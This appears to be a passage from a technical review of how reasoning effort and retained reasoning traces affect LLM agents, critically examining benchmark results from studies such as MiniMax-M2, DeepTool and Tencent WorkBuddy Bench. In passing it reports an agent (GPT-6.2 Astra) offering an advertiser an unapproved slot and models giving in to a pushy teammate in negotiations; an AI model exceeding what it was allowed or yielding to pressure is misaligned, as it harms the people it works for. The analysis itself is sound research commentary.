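*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains. Its 240 tasks test whether an agent works well in a team, for example by refusing an unsafe shortcut or noticing that a colleague needs help. Moving from default to high effort raised five models' overall scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7.

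Kimi's score fell most, by 25.7 points, on the tasks that require initiative. At high effort it wrote more tokens but used fewer tools, so it read less of the team's shared workspace and missed the problem it should have raised. This fits the early software-agent study's definition of overthinking, in which long reasoning replaces interaction. The other five models improved overall, so the drop looks like a result of Kimi's training rather than a general effect of long reasoning.

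More effort also made the models give in more often in negotiations. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a pushy teammate's proposal in 90% of runs at default effort and 96% at high effort. The benchmark counts this as failure, but the practical loss was small because the leading models' deals under pressure still averaged 95% of the best joint result.

In a fourth study, effort hardly affected the result. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, build statistical models of how people behave in a word game, with 144 runs across three effort levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the median number of tokens (not counting reused input) more than doubled for Codex and tripled for Claude Code, and both wrote longer programs. After correction for multiple tests, effort had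 no significant effect on the score each agent was trying to improve. With at most 36 runs per comparison, the study could have missed a modest gain. The data may also have left little room for improvement, in which case even much better reasoning would add little.

### Thinking at chosen steps

An effort level usually applies to a whole attempt, but some steps need much more reasoning than others. An agent may need to think carefully about a confusing test result but very little about opening the next file.

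In 2025 Anthropic described a simple way to let the model decide when to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking took place before the model began its response, so that thinking couldn't take account of tool results that arrived later. Anthropic gave the model a tool called "think". Like a thought in ReAct, a call to this tool changed nothing in the environment, but it let the model reason about what it had just learned.

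On simulated airline customer-service tasks, success rose from 37% to 57% when the model had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. On tasks for a shop with simpler rules, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%. The gains persisted when Anthropic counted a task as solved only if every attempt succeeded, for up to five attempts, so the tool seems to have also made the agent more consistent.

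The prompt probably accounts for much of the airline gain. With the tool alone, the model did better than the baseline, about as well as with ordinary thinking, and clearly worse than with both the tool and the examples. Anthropic reported no test of the examples without the tool, so we can't tell how much they help on their own. On SWE-bench, an older set of software repairs, the tool added 1.6% on average. Anthropic found no benefit when the agent needed only one tool call or when its instructions were simple.

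These results seem to contradict those of Li, Oh and colleagues, whose agents did worse when they had to call a think function before every action. The models and prompts differed, and only Claude could choose when to think. Optional thinking adds little overhead when the next action is obvious, whereas compulsory thinking adds a call at every step and can distract the model from the customer.

Anthropic has since added a note saying that its built-in thinking has improved and recommending it over the separate tool in most cases. Current models that reason between tool calls can do what the tool was for. Whether they stop to reason at the right steps depends on their training.

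### Training a model to pause

An agent that plays video games can hardly reason before every action. The model in *Game-TARS* (ByteDance, 2025) uses a keyboard and mouse and may act every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Most of its actions repeat the previous one, as when it holds down a key to walk forward. Its developers therefore trained it to write thoughts at only some steps, an approach they call *sparse thinking*.

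The training starts from recordings of people who played games while saying their thoughts aloud. This teaches the model what occasional reasoning looks like, but players often stopped moving while they talked, so many thoughts had little connection with the next action. A later stage of training repairs this:

1. The model goes through recorded games and predicts each action without reasoning.
2. The developers mark the steps where its prediction differs from what the person did. They take these to be the steps where a quick reaction isn't enough.
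3. At each marked step, the model writes a possible thought and then predicts the action again.
4. The developers keep the thought only if the new prediction matches the person's action.
5. They merge repeated thoughts, have a language model shorten the text, and adjust how often thoughts occur.
6. The model trains on the result, in which some steps contain a thought and most contain only an action.

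Suppose a player is running through a forest and comes to a locked gate. Without reasoning, the model predicts that the player will keep running, but the player turns back. The developers mark this step and try candidate thoughts there. Given the thought that the gate looks climbable, the model predicts a jump, so they discard that thought. Given the thought that the key must be in the hut the player has just passed, the model predicts a turn, so they keep it. From many such cases, the model can learn to reason at obstacles and to run through open forest without reasoning.

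The method's test of when thinking is needed is questionable. If a player can pass a tree on either side, the model may predict left where the person went right, and the developers will wrongly mark that step as needing thought. Irrelevant thoughts can also pass the later check by luck. If the model would turn back at the gate 30% of the time whatever it wrote, about 30% of irrelevant thoughts there would pass. The check also compares the model's move with a person's, which may have been poor, and doesn't measure whether the thought helped to win the game.

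Sparse thoughts are also short enough to keep in context as a record of earlier steps. Game-TARS holds the latest images, thoughts and actions in full. When older steps no longer fit, it keeps only their thoughts, which lets it retain notes on more than 2,000 steps.

Another approach is to leave the large model unchanged and train a small one to direct its reasoning. Su (2026), in *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents*, proposes a small model that learns from past experience what an agent should think about in a given situation. For example, if a slight vibration occurs long after a period of heavy load, the small model might prompt the large one to consider whether a fault is coming. Adding the small model raised a DeepSeek model's score on the paper's reasoning test from 0.789 to 0.868, where 1 is perfect. The main results don't include success rates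 on long tasks, so they are only weak evidence that the small model would help an agent finish one.

### Escalating after a failure

Models are not yet good at judging in advance how much effort a whole task needs. Sun and colleagues showed each model the task description and asked it to choose the lowest effort level that would be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A description often doesn't reveal problems such as a missing library or a misleading test, which an agent may discover only after several steps.

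The alternative is to start cheaply and see what happens. In the researchers' version, an agent first tries the task at its lowest level with reasoning. If an outside check rejects the result, it starts again from scratch at its highest level. Suppose a low-effort run costs $1 and solves 60% of tasks, and a high-effort run costs $4. The average cost is then $1 + 0.4 × $4 = $2.60. In general, if a low-effort run costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p, and a high-effort run costs c₂, escalation saves money when

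c₁ < p × c₂

This assumes that high-effort runs cost the same on all tasks. The tasks that fail at low effort are usually the harder ones, so the real saving tends to be smaller.

On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using its highest reasoning level. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30% lower cost. All eight models solved more tasks with escalation, but four cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88%. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, escalation cut costs by a median of 15.5%.

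The higher success rates overstate the benefit of escalation. Sun and colleagues calculated them from existing runs instead of running the procedure live, and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it. By this rule, escalation can never do worse than the high-effort runs alone. It also gets two attempts where fixed effort gets one. For a fairer comparison, they used the DeepSWE runs to give every strategy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows success and average cost per task.

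| Model | Lowest, then lowest | Lowest, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

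Two attempts at the highest effort level solved the most tasks for every model. Escalation had a solve rate 3 to 14 points lower and cost 10% to 38% less. This is a good trade-off for GPT-5.6-sol, where the solve rate drops by 3 points and the cost by more than a third, but a poor one for GPT-5.6-luna, which solves almost nothing at low effort.

All of these figures assume a check that is always right. A programming benchmark has one in the tests it uses for scoring, but a user who asks for a new feature usually has no complete test for it. Suppose the low-effort run solves 60% of tasks and a retry would solve half of the rest. Escalation then solves 80% of tasks with a perfect check, but only 66% if the check catches 30% of failures.

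That catch rate is realistic for a language model checking without detailed criteria. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the benchmark's list of requirements. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. On every reading, they approved both workdays on which GPT-6.2 Astra had offered the advertiser an unapproved slot.

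Starting over also requires a way to undo the first attempt. A coding agent can return to a saved copy of the project, but the agent that emailed the advertiser can't take back the email. A second attempt at higher effort would begin with an advertiser who already expects the slot.

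## Experiments that keep or remove earlier reasoning

The harness determines whether an agent's earlier reasoning stays in context, separately from the effort setting, which controls how much the agent reasons before it acts. To test whether keeping earlier reasoning helps, an experimenter can run the same model on the same tasks twice and delete the earlier traces from the history in one version. The model has to reason afresh before every action in both versions. Otherwise, the test mixes the effect of reasoning before acting with the effect of keeping earlier reasoning, as the original ReAct comparison did.

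### MiniMax-M2 with and without its old traces

The best-known results come from a developer with a practical problem. A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) noticed that many users' software was dropping the model's reasoning between calls. A widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send the reasoning back, and many applications built on Anthropic's interface, which does have one, left it out anyway. MiniMax published these scores to show what that cost:

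| Benchmark | Kind of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The company also gave the gains as percentages of the lower score, which makes them look larger. By that measure Tau² rose by 35.9%, BrowseComp by 40.1% and SWE-bench Verified by 3.3%.

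*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the company's technical report of May 2026, says its engineers ran this kind of test by removing the thinking from all previous turns before each call. The model still reasoned before every action, so the comparison isolates the effect of earlier reasoning. The report gives no figures. It lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, whereas software engineering gained least in the 2025 scores. The later test may have used a newer model or other benchmarks.

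MiniMax didn't publish the number of runs or how much they varied. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference between two single runs can have a standard deviation of about 3 points by chance, and a 2.2-point lead is weak evidence. The text-only part of GAIA has 103 questions, so the gain there is about eight questions, which could also be luck. The two largest differences, on BrowseComp and Tau², are much harder to dismiss as luck. BrowseComp has more than 1,200 questions, and even if the Tau² test had only 100 tasks and one run for each version, 23 points would be nearly four standard deviations.

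*Open-Weights Coding Leader*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also reports a different Tau² score for M2, 77.2% rather than 87%. The SWE-bench, BrowseComp and GAIA scores that MiniMax published with the model match the scores with reasoning kept. Perhaps the retention test used only one part of Tau², in which case the 23-point difference may not hold for the rest.

Stripping earlier reasoning may hurt mainly when the agent's conclusions exist nowhere else. That would explain why the loss was small on software repairs and larger on BrowseComp. Much of what a coding agent works out ends up in files and test results, whereas a web research agent may reject a candidate because two dates don't match and write this down only in its reasoning. MiniMax published no analysis of individual trajectories that would confirm this explanation, and the later remark about software engineering counts against it.

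When MiniMax tested the newer M2.7 on BrowseComp, its harness also deleted earlier context, removing all previous replies and tool results each time the history passed 30% of the maximum context, or roughly 58,000 tokens. M2.7 scored 77.8%, though it is a much stronger model than M2, and MiniMax reported no run with the full history for comparison. Still, a high score on long searches evidently doesn't require keeping every old trace.

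### Smaller gains on shorter tasks

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They used the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. In this part, the user makes several requests in a row. Keeping earlier reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 2–5%, apparently in percentage points. The researchers changed only the history, so the models could still reason before each response.

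In the same study, changing the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%, but the retention scores are averages over three seeds, which vary less than single runs. Liu and colleagues report Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score as 22.7 ± 0.9. If 0.9 is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a gain of 3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

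The layout of the history affected scores even more than the reasoning in it. A chat model normally receives a conversation as a series of separate messages. When the researchers put the same conversation, including the reasoning, into a single user message, scores were 6–8% lower. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt also changed scores substantially.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics and science problems by alternating reasoning with short programs. The model reasoned at every turn, and the researchers either kept its earlier reasoning or discarded it. Keeping it raised the score on all seven benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. That is ten more correct answers out of 240, over eight attempts at each of 30 problems, and could be chance on its own. The gains on all seven benchmarks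 are better evidence, because they would have a 1 in 128 chance of occurring if keeping the reasoning made no difference and the benchmarks were independent.

The paper also includes a version of the model trained to use tools without thinking. It solved 14.2% of the AIME problems. Together, the three scores supply the comparison that was missing from the original ReAct experiments:

| Version | 2025 AIME |
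|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14.2% |
| Reasoning at every turn, then discarded | 25.8% |
| Reasoning at every turn, kept | 30.0% |

On these figures, reasoning before the current action added about 12 points and keeping it afterwards added about 4. I'd treat that split as rough, because the version without reasoning was trained separately and because the main results also list 25.8% for the fine-tuned reasoning model, which makes it unclear which rule for the history they used. He, Ding and colleagues describe the stripped version as passing on only the tool outputs. If that's literally true, the test also removed the model's earlier programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing earlier reasoning.

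The tasks were also short. The training trajectories averaged about four turns, so the result provides little evidence about step 60 of a repair. The researchers attribute the gain to less "state drift", and MiniMax gives almost the same explanation for M2. Neither measured drift directly, for example by counting how often an agent abandoned its plan or repeated a mistake.

### Learning a game by playing it

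The largest differences appear in a test that changed two things at once. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight models from the Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek families play simple grid games without telling them the rules. Objects appeared only as colours and positions, so a model had to experiment to learn which object it controlled, what killed that object and how to win. The games had 108 levels, in 12 sets of nine.

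In one condition, the models reasoned before each move, and the harness copied this reasoning into their visible messages, where the models could read it later. In the other, the history contained only observations and actions. The paper presents this as a test of removing reasoning from the context, but in the second condition the researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode.

The models solved between 11% and 65% of levels with reasoning and between 13% and 31% without it. The ranges overlap because the models differed widely in how well they used reasoning.

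| Model | Reasoning on, earlier reasoning copied in | Reasoning off, actions only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | At least 13% |

The paper's text doesn't give an exact action-only score for Qwen3.5-9B, but the lowest score of any model in that condition was 13%, so the 9B model must have done slightly worse with reasoning than without. The gap might be only two levels out of 108, which is too small to be evidence of harm, but it contradicts the paper's description of a "uniform collapse" when reasoning was removed. Reasoning greatly improved the strongest models' scores but apparently made no difference to the smallest model's.

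The rules for advancing exaggerate the differences. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next one, and levels it never reached counted as unsolved. Suppose a model clears each level it reaches with probability q. Its expected share of nine levels is

(q + q² + … + q⁹) / 9

which is about 61% for q = 0.9 and 16% for q = 0.6. A drop from 65% to 18% could therefore come from a much smaller drop in the chance of clearing any one level.

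Old reasoning could be useful in these games. After its first win in one of them, DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned that the goal was probably to pick up the orange object and take it to the green one. That rule doesn't appear in the observations. A model without the old trace would have to infer the rule again from the record of the winning moves, and it might infer a different one. To measure how much this matters, Botos and colleagues would have needed a third condition, with reasoning on and the old traces removed.

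Models also didn't always use a good idea that was in their context. On a second attempt at a level, some models repeated their first winning route move for move, even when their reasoning had already described a shorter one. This was less common in the larger Qwen3.5 models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

### Bargaining, persuading and giving support

Chen, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) included the missing condition in a study of conversation, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. The models talked with simulated people and had to reach private social goals, support someone in distress, persuade someone to donate part of a $2 payment to charity, or bargain over the price of second-hand goods and other listings.

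The standard reasoning condition removed earlier reasoning from the context, but the model reasoned again before every reply. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the researchers also tested ordinary conversation with earlier reasoning kept. A further condition kept all earlier reasoning and presented the conversation as tool use, so that each of the model's messages was a tool call and the other person's reply was the tool's result.

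| Outcome | No reasoning | Reasoning, old traces removed | Reasoning, old traces kept | Kept, with dialogue as tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Bargaining margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

(The bargaining margin is 0 when the buyer pays the midpoint of the two sides' target prices and 1 when the buyer pays their own target.)

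Reasoning improved all four of Qwen's averages even though the model couldn't reread it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern, though two of its gains were tiny. Keeping the traces in ordinary conversation lowered three of Qwen's averages and raised one. Judging by the spread over three repeats, the loss in emotional support and the gain in bargaining look real, while the other two differences could easily be chance. Old reasoning may have helped in bargaining because a bargainer has a private plan to stick to, such as the highest price it will accept, but the study didn't test this.

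The tool-call format did best on every outcome, but we can't attribute this to the retained reasoning. The researchers never tested the tool-call format with the old traces removed, and keeping the same kind of traces in ordinary conversation had no consistent benefit. Much of models' training in pursuing goals uses tool calls, so the format itself may lead them to act more purposefully.

The format also affected how much the model reasoned. In ordinary conversation, keeping the traces shortened Qwen's reasoning on the social and support tasks but lengthened it on persuasion and bargaining. The shortening fits the theory that an agent needs less new reasoning when it can reread its old reasoning. When the dialogue was written as tool calls, Qwen wrote 35–62% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than when the traces were kept in ordinary conversation.

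These exchanges were short, with only five supporter replies in the support task. Nearly everything a participant needed to know was in the conversation, so they are a poor guide to what a research agent would lose without its earlier reasoning after 50 searches.

### Missing information or an unfamiliar format?

All of these results are hard to interpret for the same reason. MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on trajectories that contained reasoning between the actions and results, so M2 might do badly on histories with the reasoning removed just because they differ from its training data.

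Moving earlier reasoning to a different place in the context can hurt performance even if the text is unchanged. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b failed early even when its old reasoning was still in the context word for word, because the text was in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues found that rearranging the history lowered scores more than removing the reasoning from it. But the best models in *Reason to Play* did well with their reasoning copied into visible messages, so moving it doesn't always cause failure.

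To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train two copies of a model, one on histories with reasoning kept and one on histories with reasoning stripped, and test each copy both ways. Write S(kept, stripped) for the score of a model trained with reasoning kept and tested with it stripped, and so on for the other combinations. The loss that MiniMax measured is S(kept, kept) − S(kept, stripped), and it splits into two parts:

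[S(kept, kept) − S(stripped, stripped)] + [S(stripped, stripped) − S(kept, stripped)]

The first bracket compares two models, each tested with the kind of history it was trained on, so it measures how much a model loses without the old reasoning even after it has adapted to doing without it. The second measures how much of the loss suitable training removes. In an invented example, the scores are 70 for kept/kept, 50 for kept/stripped and 65 for stripped/stripped. Stripping lowers the score of the model trained with reasoning kept by 20 points, of which 15 come from the mismatch with its training and only 5 from the missing reasoning.

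A model trained on histories without its earlier reasoning might also learn to write its conclusions into files or visible messages, and then score well because it had kept the information there. An experimenter would have to read the trajectories to notice this, and count tokens to see whether the model was redoing earlier work.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *AutoForge*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on 1,078 tasks in simulated environments, where the agent had to use tools and question a simulated user. Qwen3 normally discards its earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. The researchers compared an agent that did this with one that kept all its reasoning in context "during training and inference", so each agent worked with the kind of history it had trained on. The agent that kept its reasoning did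 better.

An unfamiliar format can't easily explain that result, because the original Qwen3 training should, if anything, have favoured the agent that discarded its reasoning. But the paper's text describes the improvement as significant without giving scores or the number of runs. The agent without the change probably also kept its reasoning between tool calls and lost it only when the user sent a new message, so the experiment probably compares keeping reasoning within a request with keeping it across requests. The two agents were also trained separately, so the one that kept its reasoning may simply have learned more during training.

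The BFCL result points the same way. BFCL's multi-turn tasks contain several user messages, and Qwen3's usual rule would remove the reasoning at each one. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the version with all reasoning kept was thus the less familiar of the two, at least after the first request, and it still scored higher. To me this is the best evidence that old reasoning contains something useful, though the benefit was only a few points. (If the researchers also stripped reasoning in the middle of a request, which the paper doesn't make clear, both histories were partly unfamiliar.)

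The next table shows which combinations each study covered. "Partly" means that training or testing probably removed reasoning only when a new user message arrived.

| Study | Trained kept, tested kept | Trained kept, tested stripped | Trained stripped, tested kept | Trained stripped, tested stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *DeepTool* | Yes | Apparently | No | No |
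| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly |

The studies cover all four combinations, but with different models and tasks, so we can't subtract one study's scores from another's. No published experiment seems to have run all four on a single model. We therefore don't know how much of M2's 23-point loss on Tau² comes from missing information and how much from an unfamiliar history. M2's users don't need to know, since sending the reasoning back avoids both problems, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to train the next model to work without earlier reasoning.

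Another test, which would need no training, is to keep the reasoning sections in the history but replace each old trace with neutral text of about the same length. If M2 did as well with this filler as with its real reasoning, most of the loss from removing the old reasoning would be due to the change in format. If it did as badly as with the reasoning removed, missing information would be the likelier cause, although the filler might also distract the model. It would be best to run this test on both web research and software repairs, since M2's losses on the two were so different.

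## Which earlier reasoning an agent still needs

A harness can keep only part of an agent's old reasoning, such as the latest trace, the surprising parts, or a summary. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang and colleagues tried several such rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They argue that an agent needs a piece of earlier reasoning only until its conclusion exists somewhere else, such as in a line of code or a test result. Their small controlled tests mostly support this, but their benchmark results are harder to reconcile with it.

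### Removing the predictable parts

The pruning method runs after every step:

1. The harness splits the reasoning from that step into blocks at the blank lines.
2. A second model, a version of Qwen3.5 9B, reads the history and scores how predictable each block is.
3. The harness replaces the most predictable 80% of the blocks with a short marker and never restores them. It leaves actions and tool results alone.

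A block's score is the average *entropy* of the second model's predictions over the block's tokens. The entropy of each prediction is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. It is about 0.19 bits when one token has a probability of 97% and another 3%, and about 3.3 bits when ten tokens are equally likely.

The method deletes predictable text first because such text should add little information. Wang and colleagues prove that the information a block adds about later events, beyond what the rest of the context provides, can't exceed the block's entropy given the text before it. But this limit applies to a block's total entropy, while the method ranks blocks by their average entropy per token. It therefore deletes a 200-token block averaging 0.5 bits per token (100 bits in total) before a 10-token block averaging 3 bits per token (30 bits in total).

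The proof also doesn't account for the work of reaching a conclusion. In the invoice example, "so the cache isn't the cause" is easy to predict once the agent has written that guests never reach the cache. If the conclusion is in its own paragraph, the method may well delete it, even though the agent needs it at step 12.

The method stops pruning new reasoning once the history exceeds 42,000 tokens, the most the second model accepts. The benchmark's security tasks used about 6 million tokens each before pruning, which is more than 66,000 per call even when spread over 90 calls. Much of the reasoning in the longest tasks therefore probably stayed in context.

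### Changing the history partway through a task

Wang and colleagues tested which reasoning matters by stopping an agent partway through an office task, editing its history and letting it continue. They scored the result by the share of the task's automatic checks it passed.

| Earlier reasoning left in the context | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
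| None | 0.675 |

The latest reasoning evidently helped more than all the reasoning before it, possibly because an agent often restates its plan and main conclusions, so the latest trace already contains the useful parts of the older ones.

A harness that keeps only the latest trace at every step can still lose earlier conclusions. A conclusion from step 3 would reach step 12 only if the agent repeated it in all eight traces in between. If each trace had a 90% chance of repeating it, the chance of it reaching step 12 would be 0.9⁸, or 43%.

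The scores are also imprecise. Deleting all the reasoning gave 0.675 in one batch and 0.815 in another, apparently from the same starting point. That difference is larger than the drop from deleting only the latest trace. In the batch that scored 0.815, the agent wrote about four times as much new reasoning after the deletion (7,491 against 1,817, presumably in tokens), which fits the theoretical prediction that an agent without its old traces has to redo the work.

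A further test started after the agent had written the relevant code to disk. Clearing the reasoning at that point left the score unchanged at 0.759. The agent could read its decisions in the code, but it still wrote 2.5 times as many tokens of new reasoning as before (3,222 against 1,289).

#### A hidden error message

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues hid a tool result. An agent had run a program that failed with a Python error (ValueError), and they continued from that point nine times with the error message visible and nine times with it hidden. The agent went straight to editing the code every time it could see the message, but when the message was hidden, it always ran another command and got the same error.

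The agent lost only one step in each case because it could still find the information. It would have lost more if it couldn't safely repeat the action, as with a payment that a bank had refused. The experiment shows that results in the history save an agent work, but the researchers removed no reasoning, so they didn't test whether results can replace it.

### Conclusions that exist only in the reasoning

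Wang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in ordinary runs. At each of 265 points from 31 tasks, they checked whether the agent had a plan or conclusion that it hadn't yet put into code, files or tool outputs. They then checked whether the agent later derived something again, reasoned further about it or changed its plan.

This happened after 35 of the 52 points with such a conclusion (67.3%) and 77 of the 213 points without one (36.2%). Part of this gap of 31 percentage points comes from differences between tasks. Comparing points within the same task reduced it to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 37).

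Even the smaller gap may not be an effect of where the conclusion was. Early in a task, an agent has written little down and has most of the work ahead of it, so it is more likely to replan later anyway. These later events aren't failures, though the paper calls them "risk", and replanning is often the right thing to do.

Two further analyses used the internal states of a Qwen3.5 9B model as it read histories that the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had produced. Neither analysis therefore shows what happened inside the agent itself.

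In the first analysis, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the reading model's internal state to predict whether the agent will later rework or replan. On tasks outside its training data, the probe could correctly rank a point where this happened against one where it didn't about 84% of the time. Something in the history therefore predicts later rework. It could be an unrecorded conclusion or how far the task has progressed. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a simple predictor such as the step number.

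The other analysis, *activation patching*, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The reading model processed each history with the old reasoning and again without it. At a chosen layer, the researchers copied the state at the last position from the full run into the reduced run, and measured how far this restored the original prediction of the next token:

repair = 1 − D(full, patched) / D(full, reduced)

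Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If deletion causes a divergence of 2 and patching reduces it to 0.5, the repair is 75%. The average repair rose from 5% at layer 4 to 46% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 31.

Most of that rise is expected. At later layers, less computation remains in which the reduced history can influence the prediction, and at the final layer the repair is 100% by construction. The result confirms that old reasoning affects what a model predicts next, but it can't establish whether an agent needs that reasoning to finish its task.

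### Whole tasks without the old reasoning

On whole tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared to do much better when it lost its earlier reasoning after every step. It should have done worse if an agent needs old reasoning until the conclusions are written down.

The tasks come from *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers four kinds of work: changing real software projects, building web pages, processing office files, and security work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Wang and colleagues compared their deletion rules on 20 tasks of each kind. Under every rule, the agent still reasoned before each new action.

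| Earlier reasoning removed | Code | Office | Security | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| All | 69.2 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| Most predictable 80% of blocks | 63.9 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| Same, scored without the earlier history | 60.5 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Random 5% of tokens | 59.8 | 81.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Random 10% | 55.1 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 67.6 |
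| Random 20% | 67.2 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 67.6 |
| Random 40% | 61.4 | 76.2 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |

Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score by 9 points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the security tasks. But deleting a random 5% of the tokens also raised the security score by 20 points, and such a small deletion seems unlikely to make an agent that much better at finding vulnerabilities. All seven deletion rules were compared with the same baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would make every rule look better than it is.

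The paper reports no repeated runs, and chance seems to have a large effect on the scores in its table. The code score rose 12 points when random deletion went from 10% to 20%, with no obvious cause. With 20 tasks per domain, chance alone can give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of up to 16 points.

#### An odd baseline

The security baseline may also have been run with different settings from the pruned agents. A companion paper by the same team, *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), reports the same baseline scores in all four domains on the full benchmark, with the agent run at temperature zero. The pruning paper lists a temperature of 1. If the baseline ran at zero and the pruned agents at 1, the comparison mixes the effects of deletion and temperature. Loops at temperature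 zero would explain both the baseline's low security score and its enormous token count.

Two other results make a bad baseline more plausible. The companion paper's method also deletes parts of the history, and with the agent at temperature zero it raised the security score by only 2 points. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the same model averaged 67.1 on security over three runs with one harness and 53.9 with another, both without any of these deletion rules and both above the baseline of 47.8 on the full set. Old reasoning might still keep an agent on a failed approach, as wrong drafts did in the tests of contextual drag, but we'd need repeated baseline runs at the same temperature to know.

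#### All 260 tasks

On the full benchmark, the predictable-block method raised the average by only 1.9 points. A win in the table means the pruned agent scored higher than the baseline on that task.

| Domain | Tasks | Baseline | Pruned | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| Office | 50 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 16 | 8 | 26 |
| Security | 60 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 39 | 9 | 12 |
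| Web | 70 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| All | 260 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 102 | 76 | 82 |

If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 102 to 82 would occur about 16% of the time. Without the security tasks, the pruned agent has 63 wins and 70 losses, and its average is 4.4 points below the baseline. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* reports no overall average because each domain uses a different scoring method. Whether to average across domains matters here because including the security tasks changes the sign of the result.

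The full results also cast doubt on those from the smaller set. Pruning gained 11 points on the 80 tasks but only 1.9 on all 260. If the same runs underlie both tables, pruning must have lost about 2 points on the other 180. Wang and colleagues tested deleting all reasoning only on the 80 tasks, so the large gain they found might also shrink on the full set.

The code results don't fit the externalised-state explanation very well either. Coding agents put much of their work into files, so they should lose least from pruning, but code had the largest drop. A footnote in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* reports that when Tencent's HY-3 model got its earlier reasoning back on later turns, its code score rose by 3.8 points with one harness and 1.9 with the other. Those gains are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that coding agents do better without their earlier reasoning.

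#### Small deletions and large savings

The token counts are just as irregular. Deleting a random 10% of reasoning tokens cut total input by 61%, deleting 20% cut it by 44%, and pruning the predictable blocks cut it by only 17%. A small edit changes one action, which changes the next result and everything after it. Wang and colleagues call this *trajectory amplification*. They prove that if an edit changes the next action with probability at most ε at each of t steps, the chance that the trajectory changes is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 2% and 50 steps, this upper bound is 64%.

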